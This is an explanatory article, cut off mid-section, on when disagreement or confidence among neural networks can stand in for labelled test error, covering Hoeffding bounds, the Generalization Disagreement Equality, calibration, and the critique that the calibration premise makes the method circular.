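# What assumptions justify inferring neural network generalisation from held-out agreement or confidence

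## Test error, confidence and agreement: what each one measures

A neural network classifier assigns each input to a category. It might label a photograph with the animal it shows, sort an email as spam or ordinary mail, or choose one of four answers to an exam question. Researchers usually measure its accuracy on new inputs by having people supply the correct answers and counting the network's mistakes. Correct answers can be expensive, slow to arrive or private, while inputs are often plentiful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone, mostly using how confident the network is in its predictions and how often several networks agree. People now commonly apply the same reasoning to language models, taking agreement among several models as a sign that their answer is correct.

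Confidence and agreement depend only on models' outputs, while accuracy also depends on the true answers. Any method that infers accuracy from confidence or agreement therefore has to assume something about how they are related.

### Classifiers, distributions and test error

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. Suppose a conservation group wants a neural network to sort pictures from motion-triggered cameras by species. The group starts with a training set of pictures, each with a label giving the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions mostly match those labels. Pictures and labels not used in training are held-out data.

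Theorists treat each picture and its label together as a random draw from a probability distribution, which determines how often each kind of picture appears and with which label. The source distribution is the one that supplied the training data and the labelled held-out data, such as pictures from one forest in summer. The target distribution is the one on which the group wants to know the network's accuracy, such as pictures from another forest in winter. The two may be the same. Any difference between them is a distribution shift, and theorists define particular kinds, such as covariate shift and label shift, by what stays the same in both distributions.

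A classifier's test error is the probability that its prediction is wrong on an input from a stated distribution, and its accuracy is one minus the test error. Because the definition includes the distribution, the same network can have a test error of 5% on summer pictures and 30% on winter ones, and neither figure is its "real" error. Test error also counts all mistakes equally, which does not suit every purpose. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000.

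### Confidence, calibration and ensembles

Most networks return a probability for every class and predict the class with the highest probability. That probability is the network's confidence. If a network gives a picture 0.8 for "fox", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "badger", it predicts "fox" with confidence 0.8.

A confidence of 0.8 can be read as a probability of being right if the network is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, which is that for every q, a share q of the predictions with confidence q are correct. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. A calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, because the share of correct predictions at each confidence level equals that level. The group could then find the network's accuracy on the unlabelled pictures by averaging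 its confidence on them.

The probability in this definition is taken over inputs and labels together, so calibration, like test error, depends on the distribution. A network might report confidence 0.8 on every picture and be right on 80% of daytime pictures but only 50% of night-time ones. It would be perfectly calibrated on a source of daytime pictures, but on a target that is half day and half night, its accuracy would be 65% while its average confidence stayed at 80%. Calibration isn't guaranteed even on the source. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, an old five-layer design, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, so anyone who used its confidence to estimate its accuracy would have overestimated it.

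An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged or compared. Networks with the same architecture and training set can still differ, because each starts from random weights and trains on the examples in random order. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) defines the ensemble's probability for a class as the share of networks that predict it, so if seven of ten networks predict "fox", the ensemble gives "fox" a probability of 0.7. Other researchers average the networks' probabilities instead.

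The disagreement rate of two classifiers is the share of inputs on which they predict different classes, and the agreement rate is one minus this. If two networks predict different species for 120 of 1,000 pictures, their disagreement rate is 12%. Calculating this rate doesn't require knowing the correct species.

### Held-out data with labels

When labels are available for a random sample from the target, very little has to be assumed. The observed error rate, the share of the sample that the classifier gets wrong, is an unbiased estimate of the test error, meaning that over many repetitions of the sampling it would equal the test error on average. A single sample can miss by some margin, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it misses badly. For n independent draws, the probability that the observed rate lies at least ε away from the test error is at most

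2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For the estimate to be within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, ε and δ are both 0.05, so n = ln 40 / 0.005, or about 738 labels. Getting within 1 point with the same probability takes 18,445 labels.

The same formula applies to any network, whatever its size, architecture, number of classes, calibration or training data, because each labelled draw is either a mistake or not, and the probability of a mistake equals the test error. Seldin compares the evaluator to someone who flips a biased coin to find out its bias.

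*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for the estimate: the evaluation data must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. To estimate accuracy on the target, that distribution must be the target distribution. With 738 labelled summer pictures, the group can estimate the error on summer pictures well, but the winter error could be anything.

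Training on the evaluation data breaks the first condition, and so, less obviously, does choosing among models by their scores on that data. Suppose somebody tests 100 classifiers that guess at random between two classes, all on the same 100 labelled inputs, and keeps the best. Its score will be around 62%, though its accuracy on new inputs is 50%. Each score was an unbiased estimate before the selection, but the winning score is biased because it was chosen for being the highest. Seldin warns that calling some data a test set does not prevent this. If a poor result on the "test set" leads the researcher to try another method, and the researcher then prefers that method because it does better there, the researcher has used the set for selection and the final score is biased. Testing the chosen method on a fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate.

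Hoeffding's inequality also requires the draws to be independent. It does not apply if the 738 pictures are consecutive frames of one fox walking past one camera, because these are closer to a single draw. But an evaluator can largely meet these conditions by sampling at random and not using the sample until the final evaluation.

### What disagreement shows by itself

Without labels, the evaluator has only the inputs and the available networks' predictions and confidences. Of the signals these provide, only disagreement between the networks' predictions has a firm logical link to error, and that link requires no assumption about how the networks were produced.

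Take two classifiers f and g with test errors a and b, and let d be their disagreement rate, all on the same distribution. Each input has one correct label. Wherever f and g predict different classes, at most one of them can be right, so at least one is wrong. The inputs on which they disagree therefore all lie among the inputs that f gets wrong or g gets wrong, and d ≤ a + b. In the other direction, wherever f is wrong and g is right, the two must differ. The share of such inputs is at least a − b, so d ≥ a − b, and by the same argument with the roles exchanged d ≥ b − a. Together:

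|a − b| ≤ d ≤ a + b.

*Metric-Based Methods for Adaptive Model Selection and Regularization* (Schuurmans and Southey, 2002) describes this geometrically. Disagreement behaves like a distance between classifiers, test error is the distance from a classifier to the truth, and the inequality is the triangle inequality. With enough unlabelled data, we can estimate the distance between any two classifiers as precisely as we want, but we need labels to estimate a classifier's distance to the truth.

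For two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, the inequality allows any disagreement rate from 0 to 20%. Where in that range the rate falls depends on how the mistakes overlap. Let s be the share of inputs on which both give the same wrong answer, a shared error, and t the share on which both are wrong but differently. An input that both get wrong counts twice in a + b. It counts once in d if the wrong answers differ and not at all if they coincide. Hence

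a + b = d + 2s + t.

The table applies this to 1,000 pictures of which each classifier gets 100 wrong.

| Pictures both get wrong | Their wrong answers | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none in common) | 20% |
| 50 | the same | 10% |
| 100 | different | 10% |
| 100 | the same | 0% |

Only the disagreement rate d can be measured without labels. Jiang and colleagues found that for pairs of image classifiers, d is often close to the test error, which is striking because it could be anywhere from zero to twice that error. With two classes, where t is always zero, d equals the test error only if exactly half of each classifier's mistakes are shared with the other.

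A high disagreement rate proves that there is error. If two networks disagree on 30% of the winter pictures, their error rates sum to at least 30%, so at least one network is wrong on 15% or more. The disagreement rate doesn't identify which one, since one network could be perfect and the other wrong on the whole 30%. Schuurmans and Southey used this idea to check for overfitting, the tendency of flexible models to match their training data and fail elsewhere. If two models both have small training error but their predictions are far apart on unlabelled inputs, at least one of the training errors must be misleading, and they distrust the more flexible model. They tested this rule by fitting polynomials to 30 noisy points from a step function, measuring distance by squared differences on 200 unlabelled points. Over 1,000 repetitions, the polynomial the rule picked never had more than 2.18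 times the error of the best one available. With tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the labelled data, the error reached 643 times that of the best polynomial in the worst case.

When disagreement is low, the inequality forces the two errors to be close to each other but doesn't determine their level. If one error is known, this limits the other. For example, if the old network has a test error of 8% on the target and its replacement differs from it on 2% of inputs, the replacement's error is between 6% and 10%. If neither error is known, both could be near zero or near 100%. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, describe the extreme case, a learning procedure that returns the same constant answer whatever the data. Two classifiers that label every picture "no animal" agree perfectly, whether 10% of the pictures contain an animal and both are wrong 10% of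 the time, or 60% do and both are wrong 60% of the time. Checking the training error does not always expose this sort of failure, since a classifier could memorise its training examples and return a constant everywhere else.

One might hope that knowing how the classifiers came about would help, and it does, a little. Madani and colleagues consider two classes and two classifiers that one procedure has produced from independently drawn training sets. If a classifier from this procedure errs on a given input with probability e, two of them disagree there with probability 2e(1 − e). Averaging over inputs, and using the fact that the average of a square is at least the square of the average, they obtain a lower bound on the procedure's expected test error:

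(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

At a disagreement rate of 18%, this lower bound on the error is 10%, while the triangle inequality gives 9% for the average of the two classifiers' errors. The matching upper bound is 90%, which is too loose to be useful. The bounds assume that two training runs are independent at any fixed input. The two classifiers can still err on the same inputs, and if some inputs are hard for every run, the true error can be far above the lower bound. In their experiments with randomly sampled training sets, the estimate built on this bound was too low on every data set, though seldom by a large amount.

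### The premise that has to be added

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general form of the problem in a discussion of benchmarks. A measurement M on a set of models F does not by itself support a conclusion I about anything beyond the measurement. It does so only with additional assumptions A:

M(F) ∧ A → I.

They ask researchers to state the conclusion exactly, write down the assumptions that would justify it, collect evidence for and against those assumptions, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

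In the labelled case, M is an error rate on a sample and A concerns how the sample was collected. In the unlabelled case, M is an average confidence or a disagreement rate, I is still the accuracy on the target, and A has to be a claim about the networks' mistakes, such as that confidence matches the frequency of being right or that shared errors make up a certain fraction of all errors. Neither random sampling nor more unlabelled data can make such a claim true. By the same inequality as before, about 738 unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate a disagreement rate to within 5 percentage points, and a million are enough to estimate it almost exactly, but the extra inputs give no more information about s.

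Each method needs a premise to get from an observation about models to a conclusion about the world. Establishing that the premise is true is usually harder than identifying it. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration has to be measured on the distribution under evaluation, which requires labels.

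## When disagreement between two networks equals their test error

Two neural networks often disagree at a rate close to their test error, although the triangle inequality does not require this. Researchers reached this finding in stages between 2004 and 2021, and the best explanation so far is that ensembles of such networks are calibrated.

### From a lower bound to an equality

In 2004 Madani and colleagues proposed disagreement as an alternative to cross-validation. They split a labelled training set in half, trained a support vector machine on each half, and counted how often the two machines' predictions differed on unlabelled examples. When the training examples were a random sample, cross-validation estimated the error better. Disagreement did better under active learning, where the algorithm selects the training examples whose labels it predicts least confidently. These examples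 are harder than average, so cross-validation on them overestimates the error. Disagreement is measured on the unlabelled pool, which keeps its ordinary mix of easy and hard examples. In 26 experiments on choosing among models under active learning, a criterion that combined disagreement with training error beat two-fold cross-validation 16 times, lost 5 times and tied 5 times.

For a disagreement rate of 18%, their theory gave only a lower bound of 10% on the error. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) made a much stronger conjecture, under which the error would be about 18%.

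The idea behind it comes from an experiment with wrong labels. Nakkiran and Bansal took CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, relabelled every picture as "animal" or "object", and then gave 30% of the cats the label "object". They trained a network until it fitted every training label. On new pictures, it called roughly 30% of cats objects, while its answers for other animals were largely unaffected. Calling every cat an animal would have produced the fewest mistakes, since most cats had that label, but the network behaved as if it drew each answer at random from the labels of similar training pictures. If networks behave like this, a second network's prediction and the true label are draws from the same distribution, and the first network should match either one equally often.

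To test this, Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of classifiers on separate random parts of a training set. The agreement rate was close to the accuracy for 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for several kernel methods, and for decision trees on 92 smaller data sets. Surprisingly, it stayed close even when the classifiers were poor. Two networks that are each right on half the inputs of a ten-class problem would agree on about 28% of inputs if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, and on 100% if they made all the same mistakes. Under the conjecture, they agree on about 50%. Nakkiran and Bansal did not specify which classifiers and distributions the conjecture covers, and noted that the match gets worse on inputs from a different distribution.

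### One training set, two random seeds

To train two networks on separate data, someone with a single labelled set has to split it, so the resulting estimate is for networks trained on half the data. Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 (published 2022) that two networks trained on the same data also disagree about as often as they are wrong. They named this relationship the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE). Under the GDE, the disagreement rate of two runs equals the test error of one when both are averaged over training runs.

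Jiang and colleagues mostly tested ResNets that had fitted their training data almost perfectly. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They compared four conditions, which varied in whether two runs differed in their starting weights, the order of the examples or the examples themselves. The table gives their averages for 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 pictures.

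| What differs between the two runs | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-10: disagreement | CIFAR-100: test error | CIFAR-100: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

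When the two networks are trained on separate data, their disagreement rate is within two percentage points of their test error. Training them on the same data requires no extra labelled examples, but the disagreement rate then underestimates the error by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues varied the networks' width, learning rate and other settings, and found that with shared data the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The disagreement rate still tracked small differences in error between settings, so it can help to rank networks even when it misestimates their error. They also found a larger deviation for simple fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which disappeared when they cut the training set to 2,000 examples.

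### The same test under distribution shift

Jiang and colleagues then trained networks on one kind of picture and tested them on another, using PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that share the same seven classes. The networks were 50-layer ResNets, and the table shows results for those pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
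|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Art | 51.9% | 41.4% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

Jiang and colleagues count the last three rows as failures and the other combinations as approximate successes, though training on sketches and testing on art leaves a gap of 10 points. Some of the successes are surprising, because the two pretrained networks in a pair initially differed only in their final layer, so one would expect them to disagree rarely. Pretraining often brought the disagreement rate closer to the test error. Without it, networks trained on cartoons and tested on art had a test error of 69.1% and a disagreement rate of 41.9%.

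The disagreement rate alone does not reveal these failures. Networks trained on photographs disagree on 21.0% of cartoons, while networks trained on cartoons disagree on 25.3% of art images, yet the photograph-trained networks have more than twice the error. They agree on 79% of the cartoons, but each is right on only 33%, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 46%.

### Why easy and hard inputs do not explain it

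Test error and disagreement would be equal if every input were either easy, so that every run classifies it correctly, or hard, so that every run guesses uniformly among the K classes. On an easy input, both are zero. On a hard input, a run's guess differs from the true label with probability (K − 1)/K, and it differs from another run's guess with the same probability. Error and disagreement would therefore be equal on every input, and therefore on average.

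Nakkiran and Bansal rejected this explanation. For CIFAR-10, it implies that either all runs or 10% of runs classify a given picture correctly. They trained 100 ResNets on random sets of 5,000 pictures, and the shares did not cluster at those two values. They also tested the more general idea that error and disagreement match on each input for some other reason. For a kernel classifier trained on 1,000 pictures, accuracy and agreement rate differed by only 0.8 points when each was averaged over all pictures, but by an average of 13.3 points on individual pictures, with differences in both directions.

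The equality therefore comes from cancellation between inputs. Suppose there are two classes, "fox" and "dog", and on each of ten pictures 90% of runs predict "fox". Two runs disagree on each picture with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If nine of the pictures show foxes and one shows a dog, a run is wrong with probability 10% on each fox and 90% on the dog. The average error over the ten pictures is 18%, the same as the disagreement rate, although no single picture has that error. The cancellation works because the share of foxes among the pictures equals the share of runs that predict "fox".

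### Calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Consider the ensemble of all the networks that a training procedure could produce, and let h_k(x) be the share of them that predict class k for input x. The ensemble has class-wise calibration if, for every class k and every share q,

P(true class is k | h_k(x) = q) = q.

Among the pictures that 30% of runs label "cat", for instance, 30% must be cats. This condition is stronger than the usual definition of calibration, which concerns only the class with the highest probability.

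The proof for two classes is done one confidence level at a time. Each level contains all the pictures that a given share q of runs labels "fox" and the rest label "dog".

Draw two runs independently. The first predicts "fox" and the second "dog" with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse has the same probability. The disagreement rate at this level is

2q(1 − q).

This step doesn't involve the true labels.

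Now let p be the share of these pictures that really show foxes. A randomly chosen run is wrong on a fox with probability 1 − q and on a dog with probability q, so the test error at this level is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If the ensemble is calibrated, p = q, so the error is 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. Since this holds for every value of q, it also holds on average over all inputs.

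With q = 0.8, the disagreement rate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of the pictures show foxes, the error of a single run is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A majority vote over many runs would predict "fox" every time and be wrong on only 20% of these pictures, so the GDE does not apply to the vote's error.

Suppose instead that only 60% of the pictures show foxes. The error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The disagreement rate is still 0.32, because the networks' predictions have not changed. In general, subtracting one expression from the other gives

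error − disagreement = (2q − 1)(q − p).

A given overconfidence, q − p, therefore causes the largest gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate where the runs are nearly unanimous. At q = 1 no two runs disagree, so the disagreement rate is 0 even though the error rate is 1 − p. At q = 0.5 the two rates are equal whatever p is.

### Several classes and imperfect calibration

For the general result Jiang and colleagues needed only a weaker property, class-aggregated calibration, which pools the classes. Let m(q) be the average number of classes per input that receive share q of the runs' predictions. Let c(q) be the probability that the true class is one that receives share q. Class-aggregated calibration means that, for every q,

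c(q) = q · m(q).

An ensemble can be calibrated across pooled classes while being miscalibrated for each class. Suppose 80% of runs predict "fox" on half the pictures and "dog" on the other half. If 70% of the first half are foxes and 90% of the second half are dogs, the calibration errors cancel and the majority prediction is right 80% of the time overall. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, calibration held much better across pooled classes than within each class.

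Two runs disagree on an input with probability equal to the sum of h_k(1 − h_k) over the classes, so the expected disagreement rate is the sum over q of q(1 − q)m(q). A run is wrong with probability one minus the share of the true class, so the expected error is the sum over q of (1 − q)c(q). Substituting q · m(q) for c(q) makes the two sums identical, which completes the proof.

Without calibration, the difference between them is the sum of (1 − q)(c(q) − q · m(q)). Since 1 − q is never more than 1, this gives a bound:

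|expected disagreement − expected error| ≤ Σ |c(q) − q · m(q)|.

The right-hand side is the class-aggregated calibration error. In the example with q = 0.8 and p = 0.6, it is 0.2 for "fox" plus 0.2 for "dog", or 0.4, while the actual gap is 0.12. The bound was also loose in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the calibration error was three to four times the gap. Both were larger when the runs shared their training data than when they used separate data. The calibration error was about 0.10 with shared data and less than 0.05 with separate data, while the gap was about 3 points with shared data and just over 1 point with separate data.

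The theorem makes no assumption about the type of classifier, the training procedure or the source of randomness. It also holds under distribution shift, provided that the ensemble is calibrated on the target distribution. In the PACS experiments, the calibration error was 0.06 for pretrained networks trained on cartoons and tested on photographs. In the opposite direction it was 1.07, which is uninformative as a bound because it exceeds 1. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting performance under shift, reports that the calibration error was much higher on ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

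Calibration is sufficient for the GDE but not necessary. Jiang and colleagues give a two-class example in which 10% of runs predict class 0 on half the inputs and 20% predict it on the other half, so the disagreement rate is 25%. If class 0 is the true label for 25% of the first half and none of the second, the ensemble is miscalibrated on both halves, yet the test error is also 25%. A match between error and disagreement on one data set therefore does not prove calibration, and the match may vanish if the mix of inputs changes.

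### Why a single pair of networks can be enough

The theorem concerns averages over all possible training runs, but in practice people train two networks and compare them. An ensemble of two is badly calibrated, with a calibration error above 0.4 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. This does not contradict the theorem, because the two networks serve only as a sample from the larger ensemble. However, a single pair is informative only if the disagreement rate varies little from pair to pair. Jiang and colleagues observed little variation but could prove only a weak bound on it.

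*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides much of the missing explanation. Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. Jordan estimated that error on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of only 0.03 points, so almost all of the observed variation came from the finite test set.

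A run's mistakes on different pictures are almost unrelated. In one example, 36.2% of runs classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. Jordan measured mistakes and not disagreements, but if disagreements on different pictures are similarly unrelated, a pair's disagreement rate is an average of nearly independent events. With 10,000 pictures and a disagreement rate of 5.6%, about the error of these networks, the standard deviation between pairs would be at most 0.23 percentage points.

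This explanation depends on stable training. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of the true error across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger, whose training was unstable. Distribution shift also increased the variation. For ResNets trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.26 on sketches. In either case, a single pair of networks may be unrepresentative. Averaging over more pairs helps even in ordinary conditions. For one group of CIFAR-10 networks, Jiang and colleagues found that the disagreement rate of a single pair was off by about 11% of its size on average, and the mean over four pairs by about 3%.

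### Why the ensemble would be calibrated at all

Good evidence shows that ensembles of image classifiers are often close to calibrated on the source distribution. Jordan derived a previously untested prediction from class-wise calibration. With two classes, the variance across training runs in whether an input is classified correctly is half the rate at which runs disagree on that input. If mistakes on different inputs are independent, the variance of the observed error on n test inputs is the average disagreement rate divided by 2n, which under the GDE equals the test error divided by 2n. Jordan tested this formula on 511 tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This result confirms calibration but doesn't explain why it occurs.

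The equality can be explained for one very simple classifier, the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. If 80% of the pictures in some neighbourhood are labelled "fox", then over random training sets the rule predicts "fox" there about 80% of the time, which is also how often "fox" is the true label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture for this rule, provided that a new input and its nearest training example are related in nearly the same way as the input's nearest examples from two separate training sets.

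A more accurate classifier can have a disagreement rate far below its test error. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) compares the nearest-neighbour rule with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on data with noisy labels. The nearest-neighbour rule had a disagreement rate of 30% and a test error of 27%. The forest had a lower error, 15.4%, but a disagreement rate of only 1.4%. Voting removes the randomness of the individual trees, so two forests both predict the most probable label and agree almost everywhere. The true labels are still noisy, however, and both forests are wrong whenever the true label is not the most probable one. The GDE therefore requires training runs to vary about as much as the labels do, which accurate learning does not guarantee.

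Networks that share a training set may vary too little for a related reason. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates variation due to random seeds from variation due to drawing a different training set, and shows that an ensemble trained on one data set captures only the first. This fits the lower disagreement rates that Jiang and colleagues found with shared data, but it does not explain why changing only the seed still brings the disagreement rate close to the test error.

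In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) looked for an explanation in the features that networks learn. They compared the internal features of 20 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and found that a few features were common and many were rare. The networks tended to make confident predictions on images with few features, and networks that shared many features tended to make the same mistakes. From this they built a simplified model with two classes. Each input has either a few common features or many rare ones, and each network learns a limited number of features, in proportion to their frequency. A network classifies an input correctly if it has learned any of the input's features, and otherwise guesses. If two networks share some features but neither has learned any of the input's features, their guesses usually coincide.

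The model yields formulas for accuracy and agreement without assuming calibration. At the paper's starting values, the formulas give 84% accuracy and 88% agreement. The two rates stay close when the network's capacity changes, but diverge when only the number of rare features changes. Jiang, Baek and Kolter therefore predicted that merging classes would not change the gap between accuracy and agreement, while dividing the pictures differently could widen it. In the experiments, the gap stayed at 4 to 5 points when they merged the CIFAR-10 classes into two, three or five groups. It ranged from 5 to 10 points when they sorted the pictures by blueness and trained and tested within each fifth.

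They present the second result as a natural case in which the GDE fails. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the error was also much higher in these smaller data sets. In the fifth with the largest gap, the disagreement rate was 31% and the error 41%, a ratio of 0.76. On the full data set, the figures were 15% and 19%, a ratio of 0.79. The disagreement rate therefore underestimated the error by about the same proportion in both cases. The model also assumes how networks acquire features instead of deriving it from the training procedure.

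Work from 2026 still treats this question as open. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) argues that an ensemble gives sound probabilities if its members vary enough. It assumes this variation, which it describes as difficult to achieve, though promising in experiments. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that the earlier work on disagreement does not give conditions under which independently trained models will agree. Without a theory of when calibration holds, researchers have to check it with labels, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats the purpose of the method.

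## Why the argument from calibration can be circular

The theorem that calibration implies the GDE is conditional, so anyone who uses it to estimate a test error also has to establish the condition. Suppose the conservation group trains two networks on summer pictures and finds that they predict different species for 5% of its unlabelled winter pictures. To get from there to a test error, the group needs an argument like this:

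1. The ensemble of networks that this training procedure produces is calibrated on winter pictures.
2. If an ensemble is calibrated on a distribution, the expected disagreement rate there equals the expected test error.
3. The disagreement rate on winter pictures is 5%.
4. Therefore the test error on winter pictures is 5%.

The argument is valid. Premise 2 is the theorem, and the group can establish premise 3 by counting. Premise 1 is a claim about the labels of winter pictures. It implies, for example, that if 80% of networks predict "fox" on each of 200 pictures, about 160 of them show foxes. The group can find those 200 pictures from the networks' predictions alone, but somebody has to look at the pictures to learn whether 160 or 100 show foxes.

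Checking calibration takes more labels than measuring the test error. To check calibration at each of ten confidence levels as precisely as it can measure the test error with 738 labels, the group would need 738 labels per level, or at least 7,380 in all. It would know the test error long before it finished, and would then no longer need the disagreement rate.

The group could try using the weaker premise that error equals disagreement on winter pictures, whether or not the ensemble is calibrated. But once the group knows the disagreement rate is 5%, assuming this premise amounts to assuming the conclusion, that the error is 5%.

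Kirsch and Gal call the method circular for this reason. They conclude that anyone with the labels needed to measure calibration on the target data might as well use them to measure the test error.

### Disagreement as predicted error

Kirsch and Gal also found a shorter proof of the theorem, which makes it easier to see how much work the calibration premise does. Write p_k(x) for the share of networks in the ensemble that predict class k on input x. Pick a network at random and call its prediction ŷ. The probability that ŷ is the true class y is p_y(x), so the expected accuracy of a single network is an average over inputs and their labels:

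accuracy = E[p_y(x)].

Now pick another network independently. The probability that its prediction matches ŷ is p_ŷ(x), so the expected agreement rate is

agreement = E[p_ŷ(x)] = E[Σ p_k(x)²],

where the sum runs over the classes. The two formulas are identical except that one has the true class where the other has a network's prediction. Class-aggregated calibration means that p_y(x) and p_ŷ(x) have the same probability distribution. In other words, for every q, the true class has a share q of the predictions exactly as often as a randomly chosen prediction does. Two quantities with the same distribution have the same average, so accuracy equals agreement and error equals disagreement. Jordan gives a similarly short proof for class-wise calibration.

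Kirsch and Gal call E[Σ p_k(x)²] the predicted accuracy, because it is the accuracy a randomly chosen network would have if the true classes occurred with the frequencies the ensemble assigns to them. One minus the predicted accuracy is the predicted error, which equals the expected disagreement rate. The GDE therefore states that the predicted error equals the actual error on average. The proof doesn't require the probabilities to come from several networks, so, as Jiang and colleagues also note, the result holds for a single network if one draws its predictions at random from its probabilities. Comparing two networks is therefore one way to compute the ensemble's uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether that uncertainty is warranted.

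Kirsch and Gal illustrate the difference with two classes, A and B. Class A is the true class 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.2. If we draw predictions from the model's probabilities, they are right with probability

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38,

whereas the predicted accuracy is

0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68.

In an ensemble where 20% of networks predict A and 80% predict B, two networks disagree 32% of the time, while each is wrong 62% of the time.

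The gap is largest when all the networks make the same mistake everywhere. Stoats turn white in winter, and networks trained on summer pictures might all label every white stoat a hare. On a target of only white stoats, the disagreement rate and the predicted error would both be zero, but the test error would be 100%. The class-aggregated calibration error would be 2. Kirsch and Gal prove that this is the maximum, correcting Jiang and colleagues, who had put the upper limit at the number of classes. This case doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's condition is not met, but no one could tell that from the networks' outputs alone.

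### Equality without calibration

The short proof also shows why the equality can hold without calibration, as it did in an earlier two-class example. Calibration requires p_y(x) and p_ŷ(x) to have the same distribution, but the equality requires only that they have the same average, which different distributions can share.

Suppose 90% of networks predict "fox" on the first half of the pictures and 70% do on the second half, while the rest predict "dog". Foxes make up 80% of the first half and 90% of the second.

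| Share of networks predicting "fox" | Share of foxes | Disagreement | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 18% | 26% |
| 70% | 90% | 42% | 34% |
| Average of the two halves | | 30% | 30% |

The ensemble is overconfident on one half of the pictures and underconfident on the other, and the two gaps cancel exactly. If the mix changes so that the ensemble is overconfident on four fifths of the pictures, the disagreement rate falls to 22.8% but the error falls only to 27.6%. So someone who observes that disagreement equals error on one set of pictures learns less than someone who observes calibration at every confidence level. Even with calibration at every level, overconfidence on one kind of picture can cancel underconfidence on another within a level, as in the earlier example of a network with the same confidence by day and by night.

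### Calibration worsens as disagreement rises

One could avoid collecting new labels by measuring calibration once, on labelled data, and assuming it is the same elsewhere. Kirsch and Gal expected this assumption to fail because networks disagree for two reasons. A blurred picture may be ambiguous, so that even a perfect classifier would divide its probability between "fox" and "dog". Networks may also disagree about a sharp picture of an unfamiliar animal, but little in their training makes the share of networks predicting each class match how often that class is correct. The disagreement rate combines both kinds of uncertainty, so calibration will probably be poor where unfamiliar inputs cause much of the disagreement.

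To test this, they trained 25 Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10. They tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which introduces a distribution shift by adding downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They started with the images on which the ensemble's predicted error was lowest, then gradually raised the threshold to include images on which the networks disagreed more. At each threshold, they computed three measures of calibration error, the test error, and the gap between test error and predicted error.

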